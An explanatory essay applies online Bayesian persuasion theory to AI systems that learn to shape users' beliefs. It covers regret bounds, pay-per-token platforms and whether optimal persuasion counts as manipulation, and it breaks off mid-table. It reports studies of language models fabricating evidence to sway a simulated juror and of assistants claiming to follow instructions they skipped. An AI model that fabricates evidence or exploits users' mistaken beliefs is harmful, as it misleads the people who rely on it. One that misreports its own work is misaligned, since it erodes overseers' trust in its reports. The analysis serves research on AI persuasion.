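# Online Persuasion Theory as a Model of AI Systems That Learn to Shape Human Beliefs

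## How Bayesian persuasion works and how a sender learns to do it

Bayesian persuasion is an economic model of how one party, the sender, can change the decision of another, the receiver, by choosing what information to reveal. The two have different interests. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gave the model the form that most later work uses. In it, the sender can benefit without lying to the receiver or paying them, even though the receiver is rational and knows exactly what the sender wants.

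Online Bayesian persuasion is the repeated version. Here the sender starts out ignorant of something that matters, such as what receivers want or what they already believe, and learns it by trying different ways of revealing information and watching what people do. ("Online" is the machine-learning word for making choices while the data are still coming in. It has nothing to do with the internet.)

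Some recent work treats an AI system as the sender. *Learning to Design Information* (Li and Lin, 2025) describes a platform that sells access to a language model and charges by the token (a word fragment). The platform has an internal estimate of whether the model can handle a request, which the user lacks. The platform earns money whenever the user continues, but the user wants to pay only for work that succeeds, so the platform must decide how frank to be about the model's chances of success. In such cases, the sender is the AI system together with whoever sets its objective, and the receiver is a person.

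### The model

The state is a fact that the receiver would like to know but doesn't, such as whether a product is good or whether a request will succeed. Before any message arrives, the receiver has a belief about how likely each state is, called the prior, which the sender shares in the basic model. The receiver will take an action, and both parties' payoffs depend on that action and possibly on the state.

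The sender's only tool is a signaling scheme, a rule that gives the probability of each message in each state. For example, the sender might say "buy" whenever the product is good and one time in three when it is bad. Always saying "buy" is also a signaling scheme, but it conveys no information about the product. A scheme that always reveals the state is called full disclosure.

The sender fixes the scheme before seeing the state and then has to follow it, and the receiver knows what the scheme is. Economists call this commitment. A state then occurs, the scheme produces a message, and the receiver works out a new belief, the posterior, by Bayes' rule:

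posterior of a state after message m = (prior of the state × probability of m in that state) ÷ (overall probability of m)

The receiver then takes the action with the highest expected payoff under her posterior, which is called her best response. By assumption, she breaks ties by picking the action the sender prefers.

The sender's only constraint is Bayes plausibility, which requires the receiver's posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, to average to her prior. A rational receiver cannot become more optimistic on average from the sender's messages, so if one message raises her belief, another must lower it. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove the converse, that some signaling scheme can produce any given distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior. The sender can therefore choose directly among these distributions without considering how messages are worded.

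### The prosecutor and the judge

The standard example has a prosecutor as sender and a judge as receiver. The defendant is guilty or innocent, and both parties put the prior probability of guilt at 0.3. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts whenever her posterior of guilt is at least 0.5. This cutoff is the lowest posterior at which she does what the sender wants. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. In the original version, he chooses which investigation to run and must by law report the full result. In later versions, he usually sees the facts and then follows a rule he announced beforehand, which is mathematically equivalent.

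Take 100 defendants, 30 of them guilty. If the prosecutor reveals nothing, the judge goes by the prior and acquits everyone. Under full disclosure she convicts the 30 guilty ones. But full disclosure gives the judge more certainty than she needs. She would convict at 50%, and the message "guilty" brings her to 100%. The prosecutor can spend the difference by letting some innocent defendants into the "guilty" group. The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) go through an intermediate step in which the judge's posterior after "guilty" drops to three quarters, and she still convicts everyone in the group. That corresponds to adding 10 innocent people. He can go on until the group is half innocent, which happens at 30 of the 70, or 3/7 of all innocent defendants:

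posterior of guilt after "guilty" = (0.3 × 1) ÷ (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5

The remaining 40 innocent defendants get the message "innocent", so the judge is certain they are innocent and acquits them. She convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, even though she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the scheme to maximize convictions.

| Innocent defendants labeled "guilty" (of 70) | Posterior after "guilty" | Convictions per 100 | Correct verdicts per 100 |
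|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full disclosure) | 100% | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 75% | 40 | 90 |
| 30 (the prosecutor's best) | 50% | 60 | 70 |
| 31 | 49% | 0 | 70 |
| 70 (no information) | 30% | 0 | 70 |

As the last column shows, the prosecutor's best scheme leaves the judge no better off than having no information. With no information, she acquits everybody and is right in 70 cases out of 100. Under the scheme, she correctly acquits 40 defendants and correctly convicts 30, so she is still right in 70 cases, even though she has received real evidence and acted on it sensibly. The prosecutor, meanwhile, has gone from no convictions to 60. In economic terms, *Frequentist Persuasion* (Sood and Best, 2025) says that the sender extracts the full surplus.

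No scheme can get convictions in more than 60% of cases, because of Bayes plausibility. Each conviction requires a posterior of at least 0.5, and the average posterior must be 0.3, so the conviction rate can be at most 0.3 divided by 0.5. The best scheme reaches this limit by producing a posterior of 0 in 40% of cases and 0.5 in the other 60%, which averages to 0.3. In any two-state problem like this one, where the sender wants one particular action and the receiver would not take it by default, the highest achievable rate is the prior divided by the cutoff. *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (Camara, Hartline and Johnsen, 2020) gives an example with a drug company and a regulator. One drug in three is good, and the regulator approves a drug only if it is at least 50% likely to be good. The best clinical trial for the company passes every good drug and half of the bad ones, so two thirds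 of drugs are approved.

Kamenica and Gentzkow solve the general problem by plotting the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief and imagining a string stretched tightly over the top of the graph. The string's height at the prior is the value of the best scheme, so the sender gains from persuasion if the string lies above the graph there. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 until the belief reaches 0.5 and 1 from there on, so the string runs straight from the origin to the point where the payoff jumps to 1. At the prior of 0.3, its height is 0.6. If the prior had been 0.5 or more, the string and the graph would have coincided, and the prosecutor could have done no better than to say nothing.

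Two features of the solution hold in many settings besides the courtroom. When the receiver takes the action the sender likes least, she is certain that it is the right one. In the example, putting a guilty defendant in the "innocent" group would lose the prosecutor a conviction he could have had. When the receiver takes the action the sender wants, she is typically indifferent between it and the alternative, because if she strictly preferred it, the sender could have persuaded her to take it more often. The tie-breaking assumption matters little here. With 29 innocent defendants in the "guilty" group instead of 30, the judge strictly prefers to convict, and the prosecutor loses one conviction per hundred cases.

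The prosecutor's persuasion depends on committing to a labeling rule before he sees the facts. If he could choose the label afterward, he would write "guilty" on every file and the judge would stop reading the labels. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) finds that commitment therefore leaves him strictly better off in this example than cheap talk, the economists' name for messages that carry no penalty and bind nobody.

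### When the sender has to learn

To calculate 3/7, the prosecutor needed to know the prior and the judge's cutoff. The table shows how an error would change the number of convictions. If he overestimates the cutoff, he gets fewer convictions than he could have. If he underestimates it even slightly and labels 31 innocent people "guilty", he gets none.

The learning version of the theory grew out of attempts to relax the assumption that the sender has this knowledge. *Online Bayesian Persuasion* (Castiglioni, Celli and colleagues, 2020) considers a sender who doesn't know the receiver's utility. The receiver belongs to one of a finite number of types, each a set of preferences that determines how she responds. The sender knows the possible types but not which will come next. An adversary fixes their order in advance, so the paper's guarantees hold for any order. The same year, Camara and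 colleagues dropped the common prior and let states arrive in an arbitrary sequence, with both parties learning from what has happened so far. *Learning to Persuade on the Fly* (Zu, Iyer and Xu, 2021) keeps a fixed prior that neither side knows, so the sender has to estimate it from the states it observes. *Multi-Receiver Online Bayesian Persuasion* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and colleagues, 2021) extends the unknown-type problem to several receivers at once.

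Later papers drop more assumptions. In *Online Bayesian Persuasion Without a Clue* (2024), the sender knows neither the prior nor the receiver's utility. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026) lets the receiver consult a second source, such as a review site, that the sender cannot see. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) studies a receiver who gives the message less weight than Bayes' rule would.

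The details vary, but the papers share a protocol. In each of T rounds:

1. The sender commits to a signaling scheme for the round, using whatever it has learned so far.
2. A state occurs, and the sender observes it.
3. The sender draws a message according to the scheme and sends it.
4. The receiver updates her belief and acts, and the sender observes the response.
5. The sender revises its estimates and picks the next scheme.

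The sender commits to a scheme for one round at a time. It may change the scheme freely between rounds, provided that each receiver knows the scheme in force when her message arrives.

It also matters whether the same receiver returns. Zu and colleagues have in mind a platform that recommends content to a stream of users, each of whom cares only about her current choice. Li and Lin's receiver is a business customer who comes back every period. He has a reason to sometimes act against his immediate interest, because a platform that misjudges his beliefs may treat him better later.

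In step 4, the sender gets either full or partial feedback. With full feedback, it learns the receiver's type after the round and can calculate what every other scheme would have earned with that receiver. With partial feedback, it sees only the receiver's action. For instance, Vurankaya and Topcu's marketplace sees whether the customer bought, but not what she read beforehand.

A sender learns much less from partial feedback than from full feedback. Suppose that the prosecutor in the courtroom example doesn't know the judge's cutoff and tries the scheme that labels 10 innocent defendants "guilty". With full feedback, he would learn the cutoff itself. With partial feedback, he learns from a conviction after the message "guilty" that the cutoff is at or below 75%, and from an acquittal that it is higher. In 60 cases out of 100, the message is "innocent" and the judge acquits whatever her cutoff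 is, so he learns nothing about it. To find out more, he has to change the scheme and risk that the new one works worse. Choosing a message rule partly to learn from the response is called exploration, and a sender with partial feedback can hardly avoid it.

### Regret

Researchers score a learning sender by its regret, the amount by which it falls short of a stated benchmark. Write V(φ) for the sender's expected payoff in one round from the scheme φ, and OPT for the payoff of the best scheme for a sender who knows everything relevant. If the sender uses schemes φ₁, φ₂ and so on up to round T, then

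Regret(T) = T × OPT − E[V(φ₁) + V(φ₂) + … + V(φ_T)]

where E averages over the chance element in the sender's own choices. Vurankaya and Topcu use this form, as do Pan and colleagues. In the courtroom OPT is 0.6. A prosecutor who needs 100 cases to find the best scheme, and averages 40 convictions per 100 while he looks, ends up with a regret of 20 convictions. Spread over 1,000 cases that is 0.02 per case, and over 100,000 cases it is 0.0002.

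A no-regret algorithm is a learning rule whose average regret per round goes to zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. Despite the name, total regret can keep growing, as long as it grows more slowly than T.

When receivers differ from round to round, a single OPT no longer makes sense, and Castiglioni and colleagues compare the sender with the best fixed scheme in hindsight instead. Write k₁, k₂ and so on for the types that actually turned up:

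Regret(T) = max over φ of [V(φ, k₁) + … + V(φ, k_T)] − E[V(φ₁, k₁) + … + V(φ_T, k_T)]

They divide the whole by T to get the average per round. The benchmark is the best fixed scheme, so a sender can have zero regret and still do worse than one who can tailor the scheme to each receiver. For example, if half the judges have a cutoff of 50% and half a cutoff of 75%, the scheme that suits the lenient judges wins convictions in 60% of their cases and none of the strict judges' cases, or 30% overall. The scheme that suits the strict judges wins 40% of cases before either group, and no other fixed scheme beats it. A prosecutor who averages 40% therefore has zero regret, but one who could tell the judges apart and use the best scheme for each would average 50%.

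Other papers use different benchmarks. Zu and colleagues measure regret against the best scheme under the true prior. Li and Lin use two benchmarks. The first is T times the best single-period payoff under a known belief. The second, which is harder to match, is the payoff of the best plan over the whole horizon, where the prospect of useful information later can help keep the receiver obedient now. A regret figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which benchmark it uses.

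### What regret leaves out

Every term in both formulas is a payoff to the sender. The receiver's preferences affect these payoffs only by determining how she acts. Low regret therefore shows that the sender persuades well, but nothing more.

If a prosecutor practices full disclosure in every case, the judge never makes a mistake. But the prosecutor's regret stays at 0.3 per case, so by the theory's standards he has failed to learn. Suppose another prosecutor starts with the cautious scheme in the second row of the table because he believes the judge's cutoff is 75%, then discovers that it is 50%. His convictions rise from 40 to 60 per 100 cases, and the judge's correct verdicts fall from 90 to 70. All the guilty defendants were already being convicted under the cautious scheme, so the 20 additional convictions are all of innocent people.

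Persuasion can serve the receiver better than it does in the courtroom. In another of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a lobbyist funds a study to influence a politician, who wants policy to match the state ω. The lobbyist's ideal policy is αω + (1 − α)ω*, where ω* is a fixed extreme and α is the weight on ω. Apart from terms that no signaling scheme can affect, his payoff is (2α − 1) times the square of the politician's expectation of ω. Spreading out her expectations raises the average square, so if α is above one half, he does best with full disclosure, which spreads them as far as possible. If α is below one half, he does best to reveal nothing. A lobbyist with α above one half who learned to achieve zero regret would therefore give the politician full information, the best outcome for her, however extreme ω* was. The same paper has a seller who designs a product trial, and there the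 result is as bad for the receiver as in the courtroom. The seller's best trial turns away customers for whom the product is plainly wrong, makes the rest barely willing to buy, and leaves them with no surplus.

Pan and colleagues give an example in which the sender's learning helps one receiver and hurts another who is nearly the same. Both receivers move only part of the way from the prior to the posterior given by Bayes' rule, but the sender initially assumes they are perfect Bayesians. The first receiver moves a fifth of the way. The sender's initial messages are too weak to persuade her, and her payoff is 0. When the sender learns this, it provides stronger evidence, and her payoff rises to 1/3. The second receiver moves a third of the way. The initial messages are stronger than necessary to persuade her, so the sender weakens them once it learns this, and her payoff falls from 0.30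 to 0.25. The sender gains in both cases.

A rational receiver who knows the scheme can always ignore the message, so persuasion cannot leave her worse off on average than silence would. This is a weak guarantee. In the courtroom example, it ensures only 70 correct verdicts, compared with 100 under full disclosure. It also depends on the receiver being able to judge the message for herself. Zu and colleagues study receivers who do not know the prior, so they instead require that, with high probability, every recommendation the algorithm makes is one the receiver would do well to follow if she knew the prior.

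Because of this floor, Kamenica and Gentzkow would take any systematic harm from persuasion in the real world as a sign of some limit on receivers' rationality. Pan and colleagues prove that receivers who merely underweight messages, in the way just described, keep the floor, so the harm would have to come from some other failing. One candidate is a mistaken belief about which scheme the sender is using, which may lead a receiver to take a message for stronger evidence than it is.

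## Which parts of a deployed AI system fit the model

Applying the model to a real product means deciding who the sender is, what information it has that the user lacks, what it can send, what user response it observes and how often it can change its rule. The table gives one reading for three common products.

| Element | Platform that charges by the token | Assistant trained on ratings | Recommender system |
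|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The platform company and its model | The developer and its model | The company and its ranking algorithm |
| State | Whether the request will probably succeed | Whether the answer is right, or the work done as asked | Whether the user would value the item |
| Signal | "Go ahead", or an admission that the task is too hard | The reply, including how confident it sounds | Which items appear, and in what order |
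| Observed action | The user continues or stops | Thumbs up or down | Click, watch time, return visit |
| One round | One request | One rated reply | One screen of items |

The sender is the hardest part of the model to identify. For a shop's chat assistant, it could include the developer who trained the model on ratings, the shop that pays for it and wants sales, and the model itself. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) calls the developer a hidden second principal, because the user delegates a task to an AI that training has already shaped around someone else's objectives. A workable rule is that the sender includes anyone whose payoff changes how states turn into messages. If the shop rewrites the assistant's instructions whenever sales fall, the sender's payoff should include the shop's.

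Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a company that optimizes its recommender only for short-term measures may still drift, through repeated retraining and adjustment of settings, toward whatever influence on users raises long-run profit, even if nobody intends this. In that case, the learner is the company's whole update process.

This also complicates the last row. A user receives the assistant's replies one at a time, but the assistant's rule changes only when the developer retrains the assistant, so a learning round may contain millions of conversations.

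### The platform that charges by the token

Li and Lin's platform is a close fit, because its messages are simple and it sees whether the user pays to continue. In their November 2025 draft, unlike in the courtroom example, the user may have the wrong prior. The platform knows the user's payoffs and has learned the true success rate from past requests, but it doesn't know what the user believes.

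Li and Lin's platform finds a user's prior belief by binary search. It announces a messaging scheme under which a user with a prior at the midpoint of the possible range would be indifferent between continuing and stopping after a particular message. The actual user continues after that message if his prior is more favorable than the midpoint and stops if it is less favorable, so each choice halves the range.

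A returning user might stop on purpose to look more skeptical than he is. To guard against this, the algorithm records only his first response to the test message, then keeps the scheme unchanged for m more periods and ignores what he does in them. If he values a payoff next period at γ times the same payoff now, and no period is worth more than 1 to him, then misleading the platform can gain him at most γ^(m+1)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and m = 50, that is about 0.05, so he will mislead the platform only when he loses almost nothing by doing so. Once the platform has its estimate, it uses the scheme that would be best if the estimate were exact, adjusted to leave a small safety margin.

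The platform's cumulative regret is then at most of order log² T against either of the paper's benchmarks. Going from a thousand periods to a million multiplies log² T by four and T by a thousand, so the average loss per period soon becomes tiny. The guarantee depends on the user's impatience. If he cares about the distant future as much as the present, any algorithm the platform might use has some case in which its regret grows in proportion to T.

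A wrong prior can hurt the user too. In one of Li and Lin's proofs, he gains 1 if he continues and the request succeeds, loses 1 if it fails, and gets 0 if he stops. Suppose that 20 requests in 100 will succeed. If he knows this, the platform's best scheme is to say "go ahead" for the 20 good requests and 20 of the bad ones, and he breaks even. If he believes that a third will succeed, the platform can say it for 40 of the bad ones. He calculates that "go ahead" means a 50% chance of success, so he continues 60 times, fails 40 times, and ends up with a net loss of 20. With no messages, he would have stopped every time and lost nothing. The guarantee that messages won't leave a rational receiver worse off is calculated from the receiver's own prior, so it can fail when that prior is wrong.

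Such a user might notice that two out of three recommended requests fail, but Li and Lin assume that his belief is already settled and leave the case of a user who keeps learning as an open question. A business that audits its bills would probably notice the failures, while someone who asks for help with something different each time might take much longer.

### Actions, beliefs and false statements

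In the theory, the sender wants the receiver to take an action and can influence that choice only by changing the receiver's belief about the state. Clicks and ratings can also be influenced in other ways. Carroll and colleagues give the examples of a recommender that starts people on a lengthy video series, so that the time they have already spent keeps them watching, and chatbots that use emojis to appeal to emotion. Both tactics can raise the sender's payoff without telling the user anything about the state, and Bayesian persuasion does not account for them.

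Other systems depart from the model in the opposite direction, because their training rewards the belief itself. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to act as prosecutors in historical London trials. The reward was the rise in the probability of conviction reported by another model playing a juror, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. This reward would be useless against the theory's judge, because if her prior is accurate and she knows the scheme, Bayes plausibility keeps the average rise at zero whatever the prosecutor does. Yet one of the trained models raised the probability reported by a stubborn juror, which started at 0.1, by 0.86 on average. The juror cannot have allowed for the prosecutor's motives as a Bayesian would.

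The trained models also fabricated more than four times as much evidence per game as before. False statements alone don't necessarily put them outside the theory, even though the theory's sender keeps to an announced rule and a language model can say anything. In the theory, a message's meaning depends only on how often it is sent in each state. When the prosecutor writes "guilty" on an innocent man's file, he misleads nobody, because the judge knows that half the files with that label belong to innocent people. Likewise, if a platform says "this will work" about a group of requests and the user knows that half of them fail, the sentence amounts to a forecast of 50%.

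Users seldom know the rate, however. A model follows a fixed rule between updates, which is part of what commitment requires, but users have not seen the rule and usually have no record to infer it from. A confident falsehood therefore changes their beliefs more than it should.

### Learning without a guarantee, or an aim

Developers don't train language models with the algorithms described in the first section. They log the model's replies and users' responses, often fit a reward model to predict those responses, and then adjust the language model's parameters in small steps toward replies that score well. Unlike a no-regret algorithm, gradient training on logged feedback has no proof that its average regret vanishes. The log also contains reactions only to messages the system sent, so if the system never admitted that a task was too hard, developers cannot learn from the log how users would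 have reacted to that admission.

A system may therefore have an incentive to persuade and not act on it. Carroll and colleagues list limited data, insufficient training, low capacity and local optima (rules that no small change improves, although a very different rule would do better) among the reasons. In the trial games of Wei and colleagues, misrepresenting the evidence was associated with larger shifts in belief, but so were appeals to logic. They conclude that training can favor whichever rewarding behavior is easiest to discover. The log² T bound therefore describes what a well-informed designer could achieve by trying, not how quickly a chatbot will become persuasive. As in the model, ordinary training pushes a system toward a more persuasive rule, provided that the rule earns more reward and small changes can reach it.

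Ordinary retraining happens to share one feature with Li and Lin's algorithm. A user's rating affects the assistant only after the next update, and only in combination with everyone else's ratings. She therefore has little reason to rate strategically, which makes her ratings a fairly reliable guide to what persuades her.

A system can fit the model without representing an aim. A process that keeps whichever wording got more approval can arrive at the same scheme as one that reasons about users' beliefs, and the regret formula then gives the same result for both. *Risks from AI persuasion*, a forum post, argues that training on naive customer feedback tends to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear, even if nobody intended to build a persuasive system.

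There is some evidence that AI systems can influence beliefs without understanding. Wei and colleagues took claims that their models had fabricated and asked the models whether each was true, first outside the game and then in the prosecutor's role. The models judged some of the fabrications to be true, and more of them when in role. Models from later in training were worse at recognizing that the same claims were false. This is a bigger problem for the theory's fit than the missing aim, because the theory assumes that the sender observes the state. A system that cannot tell a supported claim from an invented one cannot make its messages depend on the difference, so a receiver who knew this would learn nothing from a message about whether its claim was supported.

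### Ratings and "persuasion-optimal" statements

Shin argues that training on human ratings turns what a model says into a persuasion-optimal signal. His case concerns what models say about their own work. For example, an auditor tells an assistant to open each of fifty files individually, and the assistant agrees but then processes them all in a single batch. With no special emphasis in the instructions, Shin ran 60 such sessions on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 (both since superseded). The models agreed to the procedure in at least 90% of sessions and followed it in none.

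In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate replies, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. If the raters see only text, two systems that write the same words earn the same reward, even if they did different work. This is true of any training process, with or without a strategic sender. Equal reward doesn't show that a system will cut corners, because one that did the work as asked would score equally well. Shin suggests that a system might cut corners because doing so earns the same reward with fewer actions.

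The next premise is that raters prefer replies that make them believe the work was done properly. This premise is about raters, and it also doesn't assume a strategist.

Shin then identifies the resulting text with the sender's best signal in Kamenica and Gentzkow's sense, rather than with the uninformative messages that cheap talk can produce. This argument needs an optimizing sender, a rule fixed in advance, and a user who knows the rule and responds to it rationally. Shin's own figures fit this model badly. A system that nearly always says yes and never complies sends an almost constant message, as in the no-information row of the courtroom table. A rational user who knew this would ignore the yes. To persuade her, the system would have to comply in some sessions and disclose the shortcut in others, so that a yes gave her some information about whether it had complied.

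The last step uses the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory which implies that no analysis of a message can extract information the message doesn't carry. If the text leaves out how the assistant did the work, even a perfectly rational reader can't recover it from the text. This is true even if the assistant has no strategy and commits to nothing. Shin had nine people judge sessions from the text alone, and by majority vote they recognized none of the 15 in which the assistant had followed instructions. Shin takes this as a sign that the persuasion succeeds, but readers whom the text had convinced of compliance should have got those 15 right. It seems more likely that the text gave them very little information.

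Training on ratings can favor statements that win undeserved trust, which is worrying even though the model only partly fits. But calling those statements optimal in the Bayesian sense assumes a commitment that no one has made.

### Is optimal persuasion manipulation?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. Rational persuasion uses honest, rational arguments, so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish manipulation by its process, in which the manipulator bypasses or degrades the target's capacity to reason. They count this as a harm in itself, even when no bad outcome follows.

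Carroll and colleagues offer four marks by which to judge a case.

- **Incentive:** influencing people raises the reward that the system receives in training. A persuading sender has this by construction.
- **Intent:** one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behavior serves an objective. The prosecutor plainly does this. For a model trained on ratings it is an open question, and researchers have no agreed way to measure it.
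- **Harm:** on one definition that they discuss, a person suffers harm if she would have been better off had the act not occurred. Compared with silence, the judge loses nothing. Compared with full disclosure, she makes 30 more mistakes per hundred cases. The 30 innocent people she convicts are worse off on either comparison.
- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. In the theory this is absent, since the receiver knows both the scheme and the sender's interests.

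The case for answering no depends on covertness, which Carroll and colleagues think is probably a prerequisite for manipulation. In their view, someone who knows about an influence and meaningfully assents to it is being persuaded. Breakey (2023) argues in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* that it is usually wrong to argue for something you sincerely believe while deliberately withholding true facts that your listener would think relevant. But he doesn't call this manipulation if the listener has compelling reason to expect it. Jurors, for example, know that rules of evidence keep some facts from them, and can allow for that. An announced signaling scheme gives the receiver the same warning.

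Those who answer yes can reply that openness is not enough to rule out manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) notes that people commonly count nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure as manipulation, although the victim can hardly fail to notice them. It also allows that a purely informational message might manipulate through the choice of what to include. The judge knows the prosecutor's rule but hasn't agreed to it, since she didn't choose it and cannot send him away. He has also designed the evidence she receives so that it just barely leads her to do what he wants.

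For the textbook case, the better answer seems to be no. The judge's reasoning is intact, but the evidence is poor. Carroll and colleagues would classify influence as coercion, a different problem, if the person recognizes it but does not accept it. Under Breakey's useful "sunlight test", a practice fails if it works only while the other person doesn't understand it. The prosecutor passes because he gets his 60 convictions even though the judge understands everything. The platform with the overoptimistic user fails because, although the user knows the scheme, he would stop paying if the platform told him its true success rate. The platform profits from an error it knows he is making. A deployed assistant is in much the same position if its users don't know how often its confident replies are wrong.

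The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative and exploitative practices, but, as Akbulut and colleagues note, only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The European Commission's guidelines exempt "lawful persuasion", which Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) describes as persuasion that is transparent and respects individual autonomy. Lawyers' summaries differ in emphasis on whether the ban requires bad intent. Privacy World reads the guidance on part of the ban as requiring that the provider or deployer intend significant harm. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* stresses that the distortion of behavior may be the system's "objective or effect". That difference could decide a case against a platform that learned its messages from payment records, without anyone choosing them.

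## Theory of exploration: what learning costs and which users pay

While a sender is exploring, some of its messages earn less than the ones it settles on later, and regret is the sum of these losses. In some of the models below, users do worst while the sender is testing, but in others they do best while it is still unsure.

### Testing for unknown types

In Castiglioni and colleagues' model, the sender knows the prior and the possible receiver types, but not the order in which they will arrive. With the same even mix of lenient judges (cutoff 50%) and strict ones (cutoff 75%) as before, the prosecutor's best fixed scheme is the cautious one. For every 100 cases, it labels 10 innocent defendants "guilty" and wins 40 convictions.

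With partial feedback, the prosecutor sees only verdicts. Under the cautious scheme, lenient and strict judges give the same verdicts, so he can't tell whether the mix of judges has changed. The mix matters because if more than two thirds of the judges were lenient, he would do better with the bold scheme, which labels 30 innocent defendants "guilty". To measure the mix, he has to send a "guilty" signal that leaves the judge at least 50% but less than 75% sure of guilt, so that lenient judges convict and strict ones acquit.

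If the prosecutor tests with the bold scheme, his convictions fall from 40 per 100 cases to an average of 30 during the test. Each judge is right in 90 cases out of 100 under the cautious scheme but only 70 under the bold one, because a lenient judge convicts 30 innocent people and a strict judge acquits 30 guilty ones. The judges make more mistakes during the test because a "guilty" signal that distinguishes lenient judges from strict ones has to be weaker evidence than the signal they would otherwise have received.

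For partial feedback, Castiglioni and colleagues divide the T rounds into equal blocks and treat each block as a single round of the full-feedback problem:

1. A standard full-feedback algorithm proposes a scheme, or a random mix of schemes, for the block.
2. The sender uses the proposal in most rounds. In a few rounds, which it picks at random, it tries out the schemes in a small test set.
3. From the test results, it estimates what each scheme under consideration would have earned on average over the block.
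4. The full-feedback algorithm takes these estimates as if they were observations and proposes a scheme for the next block.

The test set can be small because a scheme's average payoff over a block depends only on how often each type appeared. Once the prosecutor knows that half the judges in a block were lenient, he can calculate what any scheme would have earned over that block. The test rounds are chosen at random because an adversary who could predict them would fill them with unrepresentative receivers. Random selection also makes everyone in a block equally likely to be a test subject, and the model includes no step for asking their consent.

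For d states, K types and n actions, average regret over T rounds with full feedback is at most of order √(d log(Kn² + d)/T), a bound that falls as T^(−1/2). With partial feedback, the bound falls only as T^(−1/5). Ignoring constants, the bound reaches 0.01 after 10,000 rounds with full feedback and after 10 billion with partial feedback.

*Optimal Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Online Bayesian Persuasion* (Bernasconi, Celli and colleagues, 2023) largely closed this gap. It describes each scheme by a list of its payoffs against the K types. Schemes with the same list count as one, and the difficulty of learning depends on the number of types rather than the vast number of possible schemes. In each round, the algorithm picks a target list and randomly draws one of at most K + 1 schemes whose lists average to the target. It learns from the payoff in every round, so it needs no blocks.

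Total regret under this method is at most of order √(T log T) times a power of K. Apart from the logarithm, it grows with T at the same rate as under full feedback. A platform that sees only clicks therefore does almost as well in the long run as one that learns each user's type afterward, although having many types to distinguish adds more to its regret.

### When computation is the obstacle

Castiglioni and colleagues also proved a limit on algorithms whose running time per round grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. No such algorithm can guarantee vanishing regret in every problem of this kind, unless every problem in the class NP has a fast randomized solution, which few computer scientists believe. With payoffs between 0 and 1, no such algorithm can even guarantee an average payoff within 0.99 of the benchmark.

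The difficulty lies in computation rather than learning, since the result holds even with full feedback. It comes from an offline problem in which the sender knows that all types are equally likely and only has to compute a good scheme. This problem is hard because of the number of states. The algorithm for full feedback chooses from a finite list of candidate schemes, whose length is at most of order (Kn² + d)^d. With 10 types, two actions and two states, that expression is 1,764. With 10 states, it is about 10^17. The regret bound depends only on the logarithm of this number, so adding states greatly increases the computation but only moderately increases the number of users needed.

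This may not protect users much. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible problem, but a company needs only a scheme that is profitable for its own problem. Bernasconi and colleagues also avoided the obstacle in the case of a single receiver by using menus that make the receiver reveal their type.

### Learning from nothing

*Online Bayesian Persuasion Without a Clue* studies a sender who starts out knowing neither the prior nor anything about the receiver's preferences. Those preferences stay fixed, and the sender observes the states and the receiver's actions. The sender's algorithm explores first and exploits afterward.

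1. For a stretch of rounds, the sender uses any scheme it likes and counts how often each state occurs. This gives it a rough prior, which it uses to set aside messages that would go out too rarely to be worth studying.
2. It then maps the receiver's reactions. To test a message, it chooses a probability of sending it in each state, keeps that scheme until the message actually goes out, and notes what the receiver does. After enough tests, it can work out exactly where she switches from one action to another.
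3. For the remaining rounds, it uses the map and its latest estimate of the prior to compute a nearly optimal scheme.

The mapping stage works because the sender doesn't have to learn the receiver's beliefs and preferences separately. In the courtroom example, the judge's response to "guilty" depends on the share of innocent defendants the prosecutor labels that way. She accepts a share of up to 3/7 whether the prior probability of guilt is 30% and her cutoff for convicting is 50%, or the prior is 50% and the cutoff is 70%. The prosecutor can find that limit by trial and error without knowing which case holds. In the paper, the sender must find such limits exactly, because a slight error on the wrong side can stop the receiver from taking the desired action at all.

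Total regret is at most of order √T, leaving out logarithms, multiplied by

C(d + n, d) × n^(3/2) × d³ × √B

where C(d + n, d) is the number of ways to choose d things from d + n, and B is the number of bits needed to write down the products of prior probabilities and receiver payoffs. The first factor is 6 with two states and two actions, 252 with five of each, and 184,756 with ten of each. If either number stays fixed while the other grows, the factor grows only polynomially.

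The paper constructs problems with d states and d + 2 actions in which every algorithm's regret is at least exponential in d. In these problems, the sender needs the receiver to take an action that the receiver takes only at one particular belief, which could be any of exponentially many. Inducing a belief close to the right one doesn't help the sender find it, so the sender has to keep trying. Even a sender that knew the prior would need exponentially many rounds to find a nearly optimal scheme in the worst case.

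This obstacle differs from the computational one because each test uses up a receiver's decision. Even with more computing power, a company can't run more tests than it has interactions with users. In practice, it would probably assume that similar messages get similar reactions, but that assumption fails in the worst cases.

### The rates on one scale

The table shows total regret, with average regret per round in parentheses. Castiglioni and colleagues report regret per round, unlike the other papers, so their figures are multiplied by T. The table omits constants, factors that depend on the numbers of states, types and actions, and the extra logarithms in the √T rows.

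| Model | What the sender doesn't know | What it learns from | Order of total regret | T = 10,000 | T = 100 million |
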